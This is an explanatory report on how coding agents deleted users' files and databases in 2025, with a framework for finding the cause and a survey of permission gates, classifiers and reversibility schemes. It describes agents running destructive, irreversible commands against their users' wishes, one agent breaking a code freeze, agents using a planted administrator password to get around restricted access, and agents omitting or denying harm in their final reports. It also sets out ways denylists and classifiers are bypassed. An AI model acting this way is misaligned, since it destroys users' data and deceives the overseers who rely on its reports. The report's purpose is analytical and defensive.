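# Why coding agents deleted databases and files in 2025: misclassified actions, mistaken targets or permission settings

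## What happens between a request to a coding agent and a deleted file

A coding agent is a language model that writes code and runs commands on a computer. Developers use agents to fix bugs, install packages, tidy folders and change databases, and the agents often have the same access to the machine as the developer. In 2025 several agents deleted data that their users wanted to keep, with no attacker involved. An agent on the software platform Replit wiped a live company database in July. Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity and Anthropic's Claude Code destroyed users' files between July and December. An Amazon cloud service also went down in December. The Financial Times reported that this happened after Amazon's agent Kiro deleted the environment it was working on, and Amazon blames an access setting for the outage.

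There are three obvious explanations when a coding agent deletes a file or database. The software around the model may have classified a destructive command as harmless, the agent may have been wrong about what the command would affect, or the permission settings may have let the command run without anyone reviewing it. More than one can be true at once, and they need different fixes. Each concerns a specific step between the request and the deletion, and these steps are much the same in every product.

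Nobody knows how often such deletions happen. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public records of agent-related events from 2022 to 2026. Of these, 92 are failures that no attacker triggered, and 87 of those did real harm. They warn against inferring a failure rate from the registry because it holds only what became public. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a separate catalogue, lists 13 incidents without an attacker for 2025 and 77 for the first ten months of 2026. Wider use and better reporting could account for part of that rise.

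### From the request to a proposed command

A developer might ask a coding agent to "clear the build folder". The request is harmless because the folder, called "build", is full of files that a program generates from the source code and can regenerate in a minute. It sits inside the project's main folder, called "shop".

The model can only produce text, so it cannot touch the disk itself. A second program, the harness, turns some of that text into action. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes one example, in which Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness that supplies its tools and manages its input. That input is also text. According to Anthropic, each session starts with the user's request, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model can get other information about the computer only from the output of commands.

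A careful agent would therefore look first. It might propose a command that lists the contents of "build", read the list, and then propose the deletion. It might also skip this check, because a folder with that name nearly always holds generated files. Either way, it has a target belief when it proposes the deletion. The target is whatever the command will actually change, and the target belief is what the agent thinks the target is and contains. This belief can be false for ordinary reasons. For example, an earlier command may have failed without the agent noticing, or the developer may have saved a contract in "build" and forgotten about it. A false target belief is one of the three points where the route can fail.

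The model's context, the text it works from, also has a size limit. When a session approaches that limit, Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* includes a case from outside coding, in which an assistant running on the agent software OpenClaw had been told only to suggest deletions. It lost that instruction when it condensed its context, and then deleted more than 200 emails.

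To delete the build folder, the model now outputs `rm -rf build`, a command for the shell, the program that reads typed commands and runs them. On Linux and Mac, `rm` removes files, `r` extends the removal to a folder and everything inside it, and `f` (for "force") means, according to GNU's documentation, that the command never prompts the user. The Windows counterpart is `rmdir /s /q`. According to Microsoft, `/s` deletes the whole tree of folders and `/q` suppresses the request for confirmation. At this point the command is only text in the harness, and no file has changed.

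### The check before the command runs

The harness has to decide what to do with the line, and for that it needs an action label, the class it gives a proposed command before running it. Labels can be coarse. Anthropic's software marks whole tools as read-only or as able to modify things, and every shell command falls in the second group, whether it deletes a folder or prints the date. (Anthropic uses that particular label to decide which calls may run at the same time.)

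Finer labels depend on written rules. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) includes a rule called "permanent-deletion", which covers any action that permanently deletes files, folders, database records or stored objects when they could have gone to a recoverable trash instead. A Claude Opus model drafted a version that applies to `rm -rf` whatever the target, even when a comment beside the command describes the files as safe or generated. Under that version, `rm -rf build` counts as a permanent deletion even though the developer loses nothing.

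Commands can also be mislabeled, and the more harmful mistake is labeling a destructive command as routine. Overwriting a file is destructive, as is deleting one, so some commands that look harmless are hard to classify. For example, `mv` moves or renames a file, but it will normally replace any file of the same name already at the destination. In its "accept edits" setting, Claude Code treats `mv` as a common filesystem command and runs it without asking.

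The harness then applies the permission setting, which determines which labelled actions run at once, which need approval and which are refused. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. If no rule matches, the session's general mode applies. When the harness refuses an action, the session continues, and the model receives a rejection message instead of the command's output. The model then typically tries something else or reports that it could not proceed.

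Claude Code's default mode has changed since the incidents. Previously, Claude Code asked for approval before it ran commands or modified files, and the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag turned off all such prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. On 14 August 2026, a classifier replaced most of these prompts for new sessions on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the classifier as a check aimed at actions that are irreversible, destructive or outside the user's environment.

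The permission setting is the remaining point where the process can fail. A harness may correctly label a command as destructive and still run it immediately because its settings allow every command. The vendor may have made that the default, the user may have chosen it after tiring of prompts, or an administrator may have given the agent's account more access than the task needed.

In the example the harness shows an approval prompt with the text `rm -rf build`. The developer glances at it and agrees.

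### What the shell does with a path

The shell receives only the command, not the request that led to it, so it cannot check whether the two match. It runs the command with the access rights of its account, which is usually the developer's own. According to Anthropic, Claude can do anything the user can do from the command line.

Which files a command deletes depends on the path, the written address of a file or folder. The path `build` is relative, so the shell looks for it in the session's current folder. Run from inside "shop", the command deletes the right folder, but the same command run from inside another project deletes that project's build folder. Other paths start from a fixed place, regardless of the current folder. On Windows, a path that begins with a backslash starts at the root, the top of the drive. On Mac and Linux, `~` stands for the home directory, which holds a user's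 documents, desktop, settings and often stored passwords. A stray `~/` at the end of a deletion command adds the whole home directory to what the command deletes.

The output then goes back to the model. `rm` normally prints nothing when it succeeds, and with the force option it also prints nothing when the named file does not exist. The agent therefore gets the same empty output whether it deleted the right folder or named one that was never there, and it has to propose another command to find out which happened. The cycle of proposal, check, execution and output repeats until the model produces an answer without another command, such as "The build folder is now empty."

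### When the target is a database

A production database is the live one that real users depend on. Developers normally keep a separate development database, either a copy or a stand-in with invented records, where mistakes do little harm. The same deletion statement works on both, and the address and password in the project's configuration determine which one it reaches. An agent that has not checked the configuration can easily be wrong about which database that is.

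A schema change alters the structure of a database, for instance by adding a column to a table, and does not necessarily affect the records. Some tools for schema changes also have commands that empty a database and rebuild it. A second version of the permanent-deletion rule, which GPT-6 wrote, therefore names commands such as `prisma migrate reset` and `rails db:drop`, which do not contain the word "delete".

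A code freeze is a period in which no changes to the software are allowed. Fortune (2025) describes the Replit freeze as a protective measure meant to prevent any change to production systems. A freeze can be a technical lock or an announcement that people are expected to respect. An announcement typed into an agent's chat adds text to the model's input but does not change the permission rules in the harness.

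### Whether a copy exists

Clearing the build folder does no harm because the developer can regenerate the files. Recovering anything else depends on having a copy. A backup is a copy kept apart from the original. A snapshot records the state of files or a database at one moment, and a rollback returns the system to that state. In documentation quoted by The Stack, Replit promised that a rollback would discard everything after a chosen checkpoint, including database changes.

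Users may not notice the limits of such features. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before the model edits it, and the user can rewind to that state. But rewinding does not undo what a shell command did to a file, unless the model had already used its editing tools on that file in the same conversation. It also does not undo changes to databases. The developer in the example therefore could not recover the deleted build folder by rewinding.

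Backups can be lost along with the original data. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites one practitioner's account, from spring 2026, of an agent that took nine seconds to wipe a live database. According to that account, the backups were beyond recovery too, since a single set of credentials opened both the database and the place that held its backups.

### The cases of 2025

Much of what is known about these incidents comes from the people who lost data. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, gives the dates of the Replit incident (on its page for *SaaStr*, the company concerned), the Gemini CLI incident (*Incident 1178*) and the Antigravity incident (*Incident 1433* (2026)). Fortune reports the size of the Replit loss, and a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* describes the app that investor Jason Lemkin was building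 with Replit.

The software company Docker has written up both Claude Code cases. The October date is the day the developer Mike Wolak filed a report. In the December case, the user's post, reproduced in *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, includes the request, and on 9 December Willison (2025) quoted the command that deleted the home directory.

The Kiro case is in dispute. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption, citing four people familiar with the matter. Amazon confirms a brief interruption of one service in one region, but attributes it to a misconfigured role, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool.

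| Date | Product | Request | Loss | Did it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | Replit | Work on a web app for executive contacts, with a freeze on changes | Live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies | Yes |
| 21 July 2025 | Gemini CLI | Move files into a new folder | All but one of the files | No |
| 21 October 2025 (report filed) | Claude Code | Development work on Ubuntu under Windows | Files, through an `rm -rf` command | Unclear |
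| 27 November 2025 | Google Antigravity | Clear a project's cache | The whole D: drive | Mostly not |
| By 9 December 2025 | Claude Code | Clean up packages in an old project | Most of a Mac's home directory | No |
| Mid-December 2025 | Amazon Kiro | Make certain changes to an Amazon cloud system | An environment, and with it the cost-tracking service Cost Explorer in one region | Yes, the service resumed |

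## Three tests for where a failure lay

Each of the three explanations implies that a different change would have prevented the deletion, so investigators can test them separately. The changes are a more accurate belief about the target, a better label for the action and a stricter permission setting. Let *a* be the command the agent proposed, *s* the true state of the computer when the command ran, and *s′* the state the agent believed the computer was in. The state includes anything that could change the command's effect, such as which files exist, which folder the session is in and which database the configuration points to. *E(a, s)* is the effect of running *a* in state *s*.

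The belief test is positive if *E(a, s′)* was harmless and wanted but *E(a, s)* was not. This means the command would have done what the user asked if the computer had been in the state the agent believed it was in. Every agent has an incomplete picture of the computer, so the test counts only differences between the believed and actual states that change the command's effect.

The classification test is positive if a correct label, based on information available before execution, would have triggered a missing approval prompt or refusal. The result depends on the session's permission rules. If they let every command run automatically, a wrong label makes no difference and the test is negative.

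The permission test is positive if a stricter setting that the product offered at the time would have stopped the command. The test also requires finding out who chose the setting in force. If the product had no stricter setting, the test is negative and the problem lies in the product's design.

Here, the state an agent "believed" it was in, *s′*, is the state that would have to hold for its plan and earlier commands to make sense. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) similarly uses the term "cognitive errors" for an agent's failures of observation, understanding, decision and execution. The term refers to observable flaws in behavior and does not assume a human-like mind.

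### A folder that leads to the home directory

Suppose the developer again asks the agent to clear the folder "build" inside the project "shop". This time "build" is a symbolic link, a file system entry that redirects to another location. A setup script should have pointed the link at an output folder inside the home directory, but the script was missing that folder's name, so the link leads to the home directory itself.

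The agent proposes `rm -rf build/*`, which deletes a folder's visible contents but keeps the folder. Before `rm` starts, the shell replaces `build/*` with the names of the visible items in `build`. Because `build` is now a link, those items are the developer's documents, desktop and downloads, and `rm` deletes them. The command `rm -rf build` would have removed only the link.

The harness in this example runs deletions inside the project folder without approval but requires approval before any change outside it. The developer chose that setting last week. By default, the product prompts for approval before every shell command.

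The belief test is positive. In *s′*, "build" is an ordinary folder of generated files, and emptying it is what the developer wanted. In *s*, the same command destroys personal files. The agent could easily have found this out, because a detailed listing of "shop" shows where the link leads. The test shows where the error lay, but not whether the agent was careless.

The classification test is also positive. The harness labelled the command as a deletion inside the project because the path begins with "build". It could have checked where the link leads, since the operating system can report this without changing anything. The correct label was "outside the project", which would have produced a prompt under the developer's rules.

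So is the permission test. The developer had relaxed the default setting, which would have interrupted the command. Even so, the default would have asked for approval rather than refused the command. The prompt would have shown only `rm -rf build/*`, and a developer who expects a build folder might well approve that.

The makers of cc-safe-setup, an add-on that installs safety checks in Claude Code, summarize a bug report of a similar case from a user running Linux commands on Windows. A junction, the Windows counterpart of a folder link, made a project subfolder point to the user's home directory, and Claude reportedly deleted everything in that directory. The summary is second-hand, comes from people promoting a fix, and gives neither the command nor the settings. It supports a positive result on the belief test and leaves the other two tests open. The mistake is at least easy to reproduce.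 *Replication of Agentic Security Events* rebuilt a recursive deletion through links, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna caused the loss in all 30 repeated runs.

### What a label cannot contain

Many harnesses compute a label from the text of the command, so the label depends only on *a*. The command `rm -rf build/*` gets the same label whether `build` is an ordinary folder or a link to the home directory, so a rule based on that label must either allow it in both cases or block it in both.

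The permanent-deletion rule described earlier stops both, since it covers `rm -rf` whatever the target. This is defensible, and the label is correct in both states, but the developer gets a prompt for every routine cleanup, and the prompt does not show which state the computer is in. To tell the two cases apart, the harness has to look something up, such as the link's destination. But if the developer saved a contract in "build", no lookup can show that they still need it.

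The same limit applies to databases. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small language models ordinary tasks on test databases that held both production and staging data. On one of these, Valkey, `FLUSHDB` empties whichever numbered database the session is connected to, without naming it. Every session started in the production database. Of the 57 trials on Valkey that ended in permanent loss, 23 involved a `FLUSHDB` that the agent meant for staging.

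### Several positives at once

Small changes to the link example produce different results.

| What happened | Belief test | Classification test | Permission test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness took the link for a project folder, and the developer had allowed deletions there | Positive | Positive | Positive; the developer chose |
| The developer had switched off all prompts | Positive | Negative: no label would have mattered | Positive; the developer chose |
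| The harness asked, and the developer approved | Positive | Negative: the label did lead to a prompt | Positive only if the product offered an outright ban on such deletions |
| As in the first row, but a listing had shown the agent where the link led, and the developer had told it to stay inside the project | Negative | Positive | Positive; the developer chose |

The same incident can test positive on two or all three tests, because each positive identifies a change that could have prevented the loss. Ezell and colleagues likewise treat the agent's error as the last step before an incident, arising from the system's design and the circumstances of use, including how much access the agent had. They accept that their categories overlap and recommend choosing whichever helps to find a fix.

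*Replication of Agentic Security Events* also provides experimental evidence that causes overlap. It took the harmful step from each of 208 sessions in which an agent had caused harm, and had the same model choose that step again with one thing changed. In 62 sessions, two or more different changes each cut the rate of harm by at least half.

Catalogues that allow one cause per incident hide this. In the same study, labelers chose the cause closest to the agent's decision and used "unchecked authority" only when no other cause fitted. Of 72 incidents that did harm outside tests and demonstrations, they labeled 23 "wrong target" and 21 "unchecked authority". Permissions may have mattered in more than those 21, since the deletion through the link would count as a wrong target even though a stricter setting would have interrupted it.

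A positive permission test is not very informative by itself, because almost any product that can ask before every command will pass it after almost any accident. It matters more who chose the looser setting and what they knew at the time. The test also assumes the agent would try only that command, but a real agent can try something else after a refusal. Kaya and colleagues restricted their agents' database accounts and planted an administrator's password in a table. In 24 of 4,032 trials, an agent read the password and used it. That is rare, but it means stopping one command does not always prevent the damage.

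### When the agent had the facts and a rule

The three tests do not explain the case in the last row of the table. The agent's picture of the computer was accurate, so *E(a, s′)* was already harmful. The classification and permission tests are still positive, but they only show how someone could have stopped the command, not why the agent proposed it. In this fourth possibility, the agent had the relevant facts and a rule against the action, and acted anyway. Better information would not have helped, so the remaining options are a model that follows such rules more reliably or a lock that does not depend on the model.

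Evidence must show that both the rule and the facts were in the model's input when it proposed the command. In a long session, a summary may have replaced the rule. A log can show whether both were present, but it is harder to tell whether the facts influenced the model's choice, for instance when the only sign of the link was one line in a listing of several hundred.

The reruns partly measure the fourth possibility. In 42 of the 208 harmful sessions, the model kept choosing the harmful step, and no single change halved the harm, not even a warning about the hazard in the last output before the step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 22 of these sessions, Gemini 3.5 Flash for 15 and GPT-5.6-luna for none. A session could be counted even if nobody had forbidden the action, so the count covers only the part about facts. Labelers gave 8 of the catalogue's 199 incidents the label "instruction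 disregard", which covers only the part about rules. Neither figure shows how often the fourth possibility occurs, but the 42 sessions suggest that an agent with the right facts may not stop.

### What counts as evidence

An investigator needs different records for each test. The belief test requires the outputs the agent had received, the text it wrote before acting, and the state of the target before and after. The classification test requires the harness's log, showing the action's label and the rule that applied. The permission test requires the settings in force, the rights of the agent's account, and the options the product offered on the date of the incident.

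Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep nearly all of this, including the exact model version and any changes to the surrounding software. Only the user has some of this information, such as which accounts the agent could use. Logs also expire. Ezell and colleagues report that in August 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and approved customers could arrange for it to keep none.

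Public reports rarely contain such records. According to *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, they usually omit the model and its version, its standing instructions, the earlier conversation and the output just before the harmful action. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw that let attackers extract private data from Microsoft's Copilot through hidden instructions in an email. They could not tell from the public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The same ambiguity makes it hard to tell a positive belief test from the fourth possibility. When the records are missing, the right result is "unknown", not "negative".

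### Why a confession is weak evidence

After a deletion, users often ask the agent why it did it. The Replit agent's answer, "I panicked", became the best-known line from the incident. The model wrote it afterwards, in reply to an upset user, so it isn't reliable evidence of what caused the deletion.

When someone asks an agent why it deleted something, the model generates a plausible reply based on the whole conversation, including the question. It has no separate record of its reasons to consult. A different model given the same conversation could write an equally fluent explanation of a decision it never made. The wording of the question also matters, since an accusatory question makes an apology more likely.

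A confession can still be useful for the facts it contains. An investigator can check the command an agent says it ran against the log, but has no comparable record for checking its stated motive. Text the agent wrote before acting is better evidence because it was part of the process that led to the command. However, Ezell and colleagues note that the reasoning a model writes out does not always match the reasoning behind its output.

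Agents' accounts of what happened are also unreliable. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, software inspected the files, databases and other records after each session to determine whether harm had occurred. Agents running Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in their final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions (57%), and those running GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49 (37%). The researchers therefore excluded the agents' explanations when looking for causes, and used transcripts only to establish what an agent had seen before it acted.

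Kaya and colleagues, by contrast, found that at least one in five damaging database trials ended without a usable report from the agent, usually because it had run out of turns. Of the reports that agents did write, at least 4% missed or denied the change. Both figures are minimums because the scoring program accepted some misleading reports. The studies used different models, tasks and scoring, so the gap between 4% and 57% does not show that one group of models is more truthful than the other.

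These figures also don't measure how often agents lie. An agent that is wrong about its target will usually be wrong about the result as well. In the link example, `rm` prints nothing, and the agent reports that the build folder is now empty. It doesn't mention the loss of the developer's documents because it has no information about it. For the belief test, a cheerful final report like this may even be mild evidence that the agent had a false belief about its target, though the report would look the same if the agent were concealing the damage.

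### How accurate the incident reports are

People's accounts need checking too. For *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, language-model agents collected records of 253 incidents. Another agent then compared each record with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's own review or the victim's account. It confirmed 168 records unchanged and 76 after a correction. Two conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed.

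About 30% of the records needed correcting. Most of the errors were wrong numbers, dates or model names, and some may have come from the agents that compiled the records rather than from the original reporting. A wrong date can change the result of the permission test, because default settings change over time, as Claude Code's did in August 2026.

Confirmation is also a modest standard here, because it means only that a record agrees with its best source, which is often the vendor or the person who lost the data. Kumar and colleagues likewise say that the supporting quotation they require for every record in their registry is not independent proof, though they rate 457 of the 487 records as high-confidence. They mark the AI's causal role as debatable in 113 records.

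One of the two contradicted records concerns the Swedish television series *The Challenge Sverige*. On 14 October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the show's finished second season about five weeks before its premiere. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the edited episodes. Örn (2026) summarized the story the same day in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, for the Swedish news service Omni. At that point the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it did not know of the claim about AI.

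TV4 then investigated and concluded that human error had caused the deletion, with no AI involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so editors could recut the season, but the premiere moved to 2027.

Other outlets kept the original story alongside the correction. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* attributes the loss to an agent, but the article includes TV4's finding that the cause was "the human factor". Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, put human error in the subheading but then said an AI agent had wiped the season. Anyone who collected incidents by headline would have counted this one as an agent failure.

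TV4 commissioned the series and has an interest in how the story is told. But it is the only party known to have investigated, and the competing account relies on anonymous sources. Neither side has published a command, a log or the server's access settings, so no one can apply the three tests.

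## How a command gets labelled safe or destructive

The classification test depends on how the harness labels an action. Current harnesses compare the command with a list of patterns, read a description supplied by the tool's maker, or use a second model to classify it. A proposal from November 2026 would instead rank actions by whether anyone could undo them. Each method uses different information and fails when that information leaves out a fact needed to label the action correctly.

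### Lists of command patterns

The simplest method compares the command's text with patterns, as Claude Code's deny and allow rules do. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) calls the two sets of patterns the denylist and the allowlist. If a command matches neither, the user or a second model decides.

Patterns often contain a wildcard, a symbol that matches any text. In one of Chen and Lin's examples, the developers of a GitHub project wanted to stop Claude Code from printing settings files that often contain passwords. Their denylist contains `cat *.env*`, which blocks the usual way of printing such a file but not `cp .env /dev/stdout`, which copies the file to the screen. Similarly, a list that forbids `rm` does not stop `find build -delete`, which also removes the folder and everything in it. Chen and Lin found gaps like this in most of the real denylists they tested.

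An allowlist fails when a pattern matches commands its writer didn't intend to allow. A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` allows any Python program, including one that deletes every file the account can reach. OpenAI therefore recommends narrow rules for its coding agent Codex, such as one for `cargo test`, which runs a Rust project's tests. In Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier replaces most permission prompts, the harness ignores allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules will always be incomplete. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted AWK, a text-processing program that can start other commands.

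### Harmless-looking commands that run other code

Even a narrow rule that allows a command also allows any code the command starts. A test suite is a set of small programs that check whether the software works. If the software uses a database, the suite often begins by deleting the tables and creating them again, so that every test starts from the same records. This is harmless on a test database, but if the project's configuration points to the production database, running the suite with `cargo test` deletes live records. A harness with OpenAI's example rule runs that command without requiring approval. Nothing in the command suggests deletion, and the agent may never have opened the file that contains the deletion code.

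Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested agents on tasks with this problem. In one task the user asks for a database migration, a scripted schema change, and names the command `make migrate`. The program `make` looks up the word "migrate" in a project file called the Makefile and runs the commands listed there. In this project those commands performed the migration and also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command, and the data was lost. (Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna as the classifier in these runs, so the result may differ with Anthropic's own model.)

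The belief test is positive here because the agent thought the command was an ordinary migration. The classification test is also positive if the settings would have stopped a command labelled destructive, since anyone could have read the Makefile before the command ran.

Wu and colleagues also describe two projects in which an agent proposes the same command, `make clean && make`, to remove generated files and rebuild the program. The "clean" step deletes the build folder in one project, but in the other it deletes the source code and the project's version history.

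### Descriptions supplied by tool makers

Agents also use tools other than the shell, for example to delete a file or query a database. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a program called a server offer tools to any compatible harness. Since March 2025, tool makers have been able to attach hints about what a tool does. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the four hints about risk and the value a harness should assume when one is missing.

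| Hint | What it tells the harness | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, rather than only add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with external people or systems | True |

A harness might run a read-only tool without asking and show a warning before running a destructive one. Under the protocol's defaults, a tool without hints counts as potentially destructive, but the protocol's maintainers report that many servers ship without hints and that harnesses vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

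A hint describes the tool rather than the individual call, so a tool that can run any database query has the same hints whether the query counts customer records or deletes them. The hints also don't cover backups or which database the tool is connected to.

Hints can also be false. A server can declare a tool read-only and use it to delete files. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a harness could use a flag it couldn't trust. The Model Context Protocol's official C# documentation, *Class ToolAnnotations*, tells developers never to base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers. But the maintainers say most harnesses trust any server the user has installed.

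### A second model that judges each action

A second model can check things that a pattern or hint cannot, such as whether the user asked for the deletion. Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced this kind of review in 2026, after the 2025 incidents.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the harness allows read-only tools and edits to files inside the project, because users can review those edits through version control. Shell commands and most other actions go to the classifier, which first makes a quick decision to allow or block, with instructions to err toward blocking. If it decides to block, it examines the same input again, this time writing out its reasoning, and may reverse the decision. In Anthropic's tests, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second pass cut that to 0.4% but let more harmful actions through.

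The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they cannot bias the classifier toward approval. It also removes the output of earlier commands, which could contain an attacker's instructions. Without that output, the classifier can miss a danger that lies in the command's target. In the earlier example of a link to the home directory, the classifier would receive the request to clear "build" and the command `rm -rf build/*`, but not the listing that showed where the link led.

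Anthropic has since restored some of this information. According to its August 2026 announcement, the classifier now receives the project's current status before a Git command that could discard unsaved work, such as `git reset --hard`.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the command as dangerous but wrongly determined that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of proposed code changes) has not asked the agent to force-push, which can overwrite the project's shared history. The label therefore depends on both the command and what the user meant, and the classifier can misjudge either.

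*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, Auto-review. Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted area that confines changes to chosen folders and blocks network access. A second agent reviews only requests to go beyond those limits. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions reached the reviewer, which rejected seven. This setup limits how far a mistake can spread, but the reviewer never examines a deletion inside the sandbox, even if the folder holds the user's only copy of something.

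### How often the second model is wrong

Published rates of misses (harmful actions the model allowed) and false alarms (harmless actions it blocked) vary widely, mostly because the test sets differ. Besides the companies' own tests, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent one. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 requests with a clear purpose but often an unclear scope, such as canceling "my stale job for ticket 4812" when similarly named jobs belonged to other people.

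| System and source | Date | Test set | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic | By April 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted; 10,000 real tool calls for false alarms | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, Anthropic | By April 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not given |
| Auto mode, Ji and colleagues | April 2026 | 253 actions that followed the 128 requests | 81.0% | 19.8% |
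| Auto-review, Trębacz and colleagues | April 2026 | Synthetic cases of overeager behavior; real requests to leave the sandbox for false alarms | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Auto mode, Anthropic | August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands shown to testers in a coding study | 11% | Not given |
| Auto mode, Anthropic | August 2026 | Synthetic attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | 7%, down from 12% before fixes | Not given |

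Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate for actions of that kind could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. But these actions were real mistakes by an agent trying to help, so they resemble the 2025 deletions more closely than synthetic data theft does.

The 81% miss rate that Ji and colleagues report includes harmful actions that the classifier never judged. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows automatically, and 51 of those edits were harmful. For instance, when the normal command for deleting stored files was missing, the agent often edited the project file that listed them instead. The classifier judged the other 160 actions. It missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

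The researchers caution against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because their test deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side. That makes the test hard, but it is still relevant because someone who asks an agent to clean up old files also leaves it to work out which files they mean. A Claude Opus model assigned the "harmful" and "harmless" labels, and a human checker agreed with 44 of the 50 sampled labels.

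In the August study, Anthropic's vendor showed each of 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary approval prompt, and only 143 refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers were working in a test environment and had no data of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful with their own projects.

OpenAI's 0.9% is the share of real requests that Auto-review rejected in a comparison with requests that users had approved. It only approximates a false-alarm rate, because some of those rejections may have been right. The 9.7% is the share of synthetic cases that Auto-review failed to reject. Those cases covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations, so the figure isn't a miss rate for deletions alone.

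### Trying the command out first

Wu and colleagues propose labelling a command by its observed effects. Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of an isolated workspace, runs the command there and gives a second model a short report of what changed. If the second model approves the changes, Caper keeps them. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

For `make migrate`, the report showed that the database file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command. The agent then read the migration script, copied the database and ran the script on its own, without the step that deleted tables.

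To measure the benefit, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a control with the same files, request and command but a harmless tool. Without any approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. A checker based mainly on written rules reduced this to 69.6%, and auto mode, again with the substitute classifier, reduced it to 62.7%. Caper reduced it to 7.8% and blocked the command in only 1.0% of the controls.

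Wu and colleagues also tested whether stricter screening could do the same without running anything. They had the same model predict each command's effects from the command and the files it referred to. Harm fell to 3.9%, but the model achieved this by blocking too much, including 61.8% of the safe controls.

These tasks hide the danger inside a tool, which is the situation Caper was built for, so they don't show how often this happens with ordinary commands. Caper also can't safely try out a command that changes a production database hosted on another server. The sandbox blocks the connection, so Caper's report shows that the command tried to connect but not which records it would have deleted.

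### Classes based on whether anyone can undo the action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) labels commands by how recoverable their effects are. Its scheme, Reversibility Classes, has five levels, from R0 for no effect to R4 for irreversible. The scheme starts from a registry that gives each known tool a class and a reason for it. The class normally reflects the broadest effect the tool can have, but written rules can lower it for specific, narrower uses.

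A database query that begins with `SELECT` normally only reads data, but it can also call a function that changes data. Waghmare and Sufi therefore want each rule that lowers a command's risk rating to describe a use known to be safe, instead of checking that the command contains no dangerous words.

An action belongs in R1, "restorable", only if it meets three requirements:

1. Someone or something has recorded the previous state in full, either in an accessible version history or in a copy made before the action.
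2. The user or agent responsible for the action can already write that state back without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A complete backup satisfies only the first requirement. The action fails the second if only an administrator can restore the backup. If the action published a private document, people who read it will still know what it said after the old file is restored.

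The same command can therefore belong in different classes. Suppose the project "shop" keeps its database in a single file, and the agent proposes `rm shop.db`. The last column of the table applies Waghmare and Sufi's definitions to that command.

| Class | Definition | Suggested policy | When `rm shop.db` belongs here |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Run it | Never, if the file exists |
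| R1, restorable | The action meets all three requirements | Run it, then notify the user | It is a private test database, and the harness has just saved a full copy that the agent can put back |
| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | It holds invented records, and a script can generate a similar set in five minutes |
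| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort, or the action affects access or availability | Ask every time | It is the live database with a complete backup, but the shop is offline until someone restores it |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the result | Never run it without explicit authorization | It is the live database, and there is no backup |

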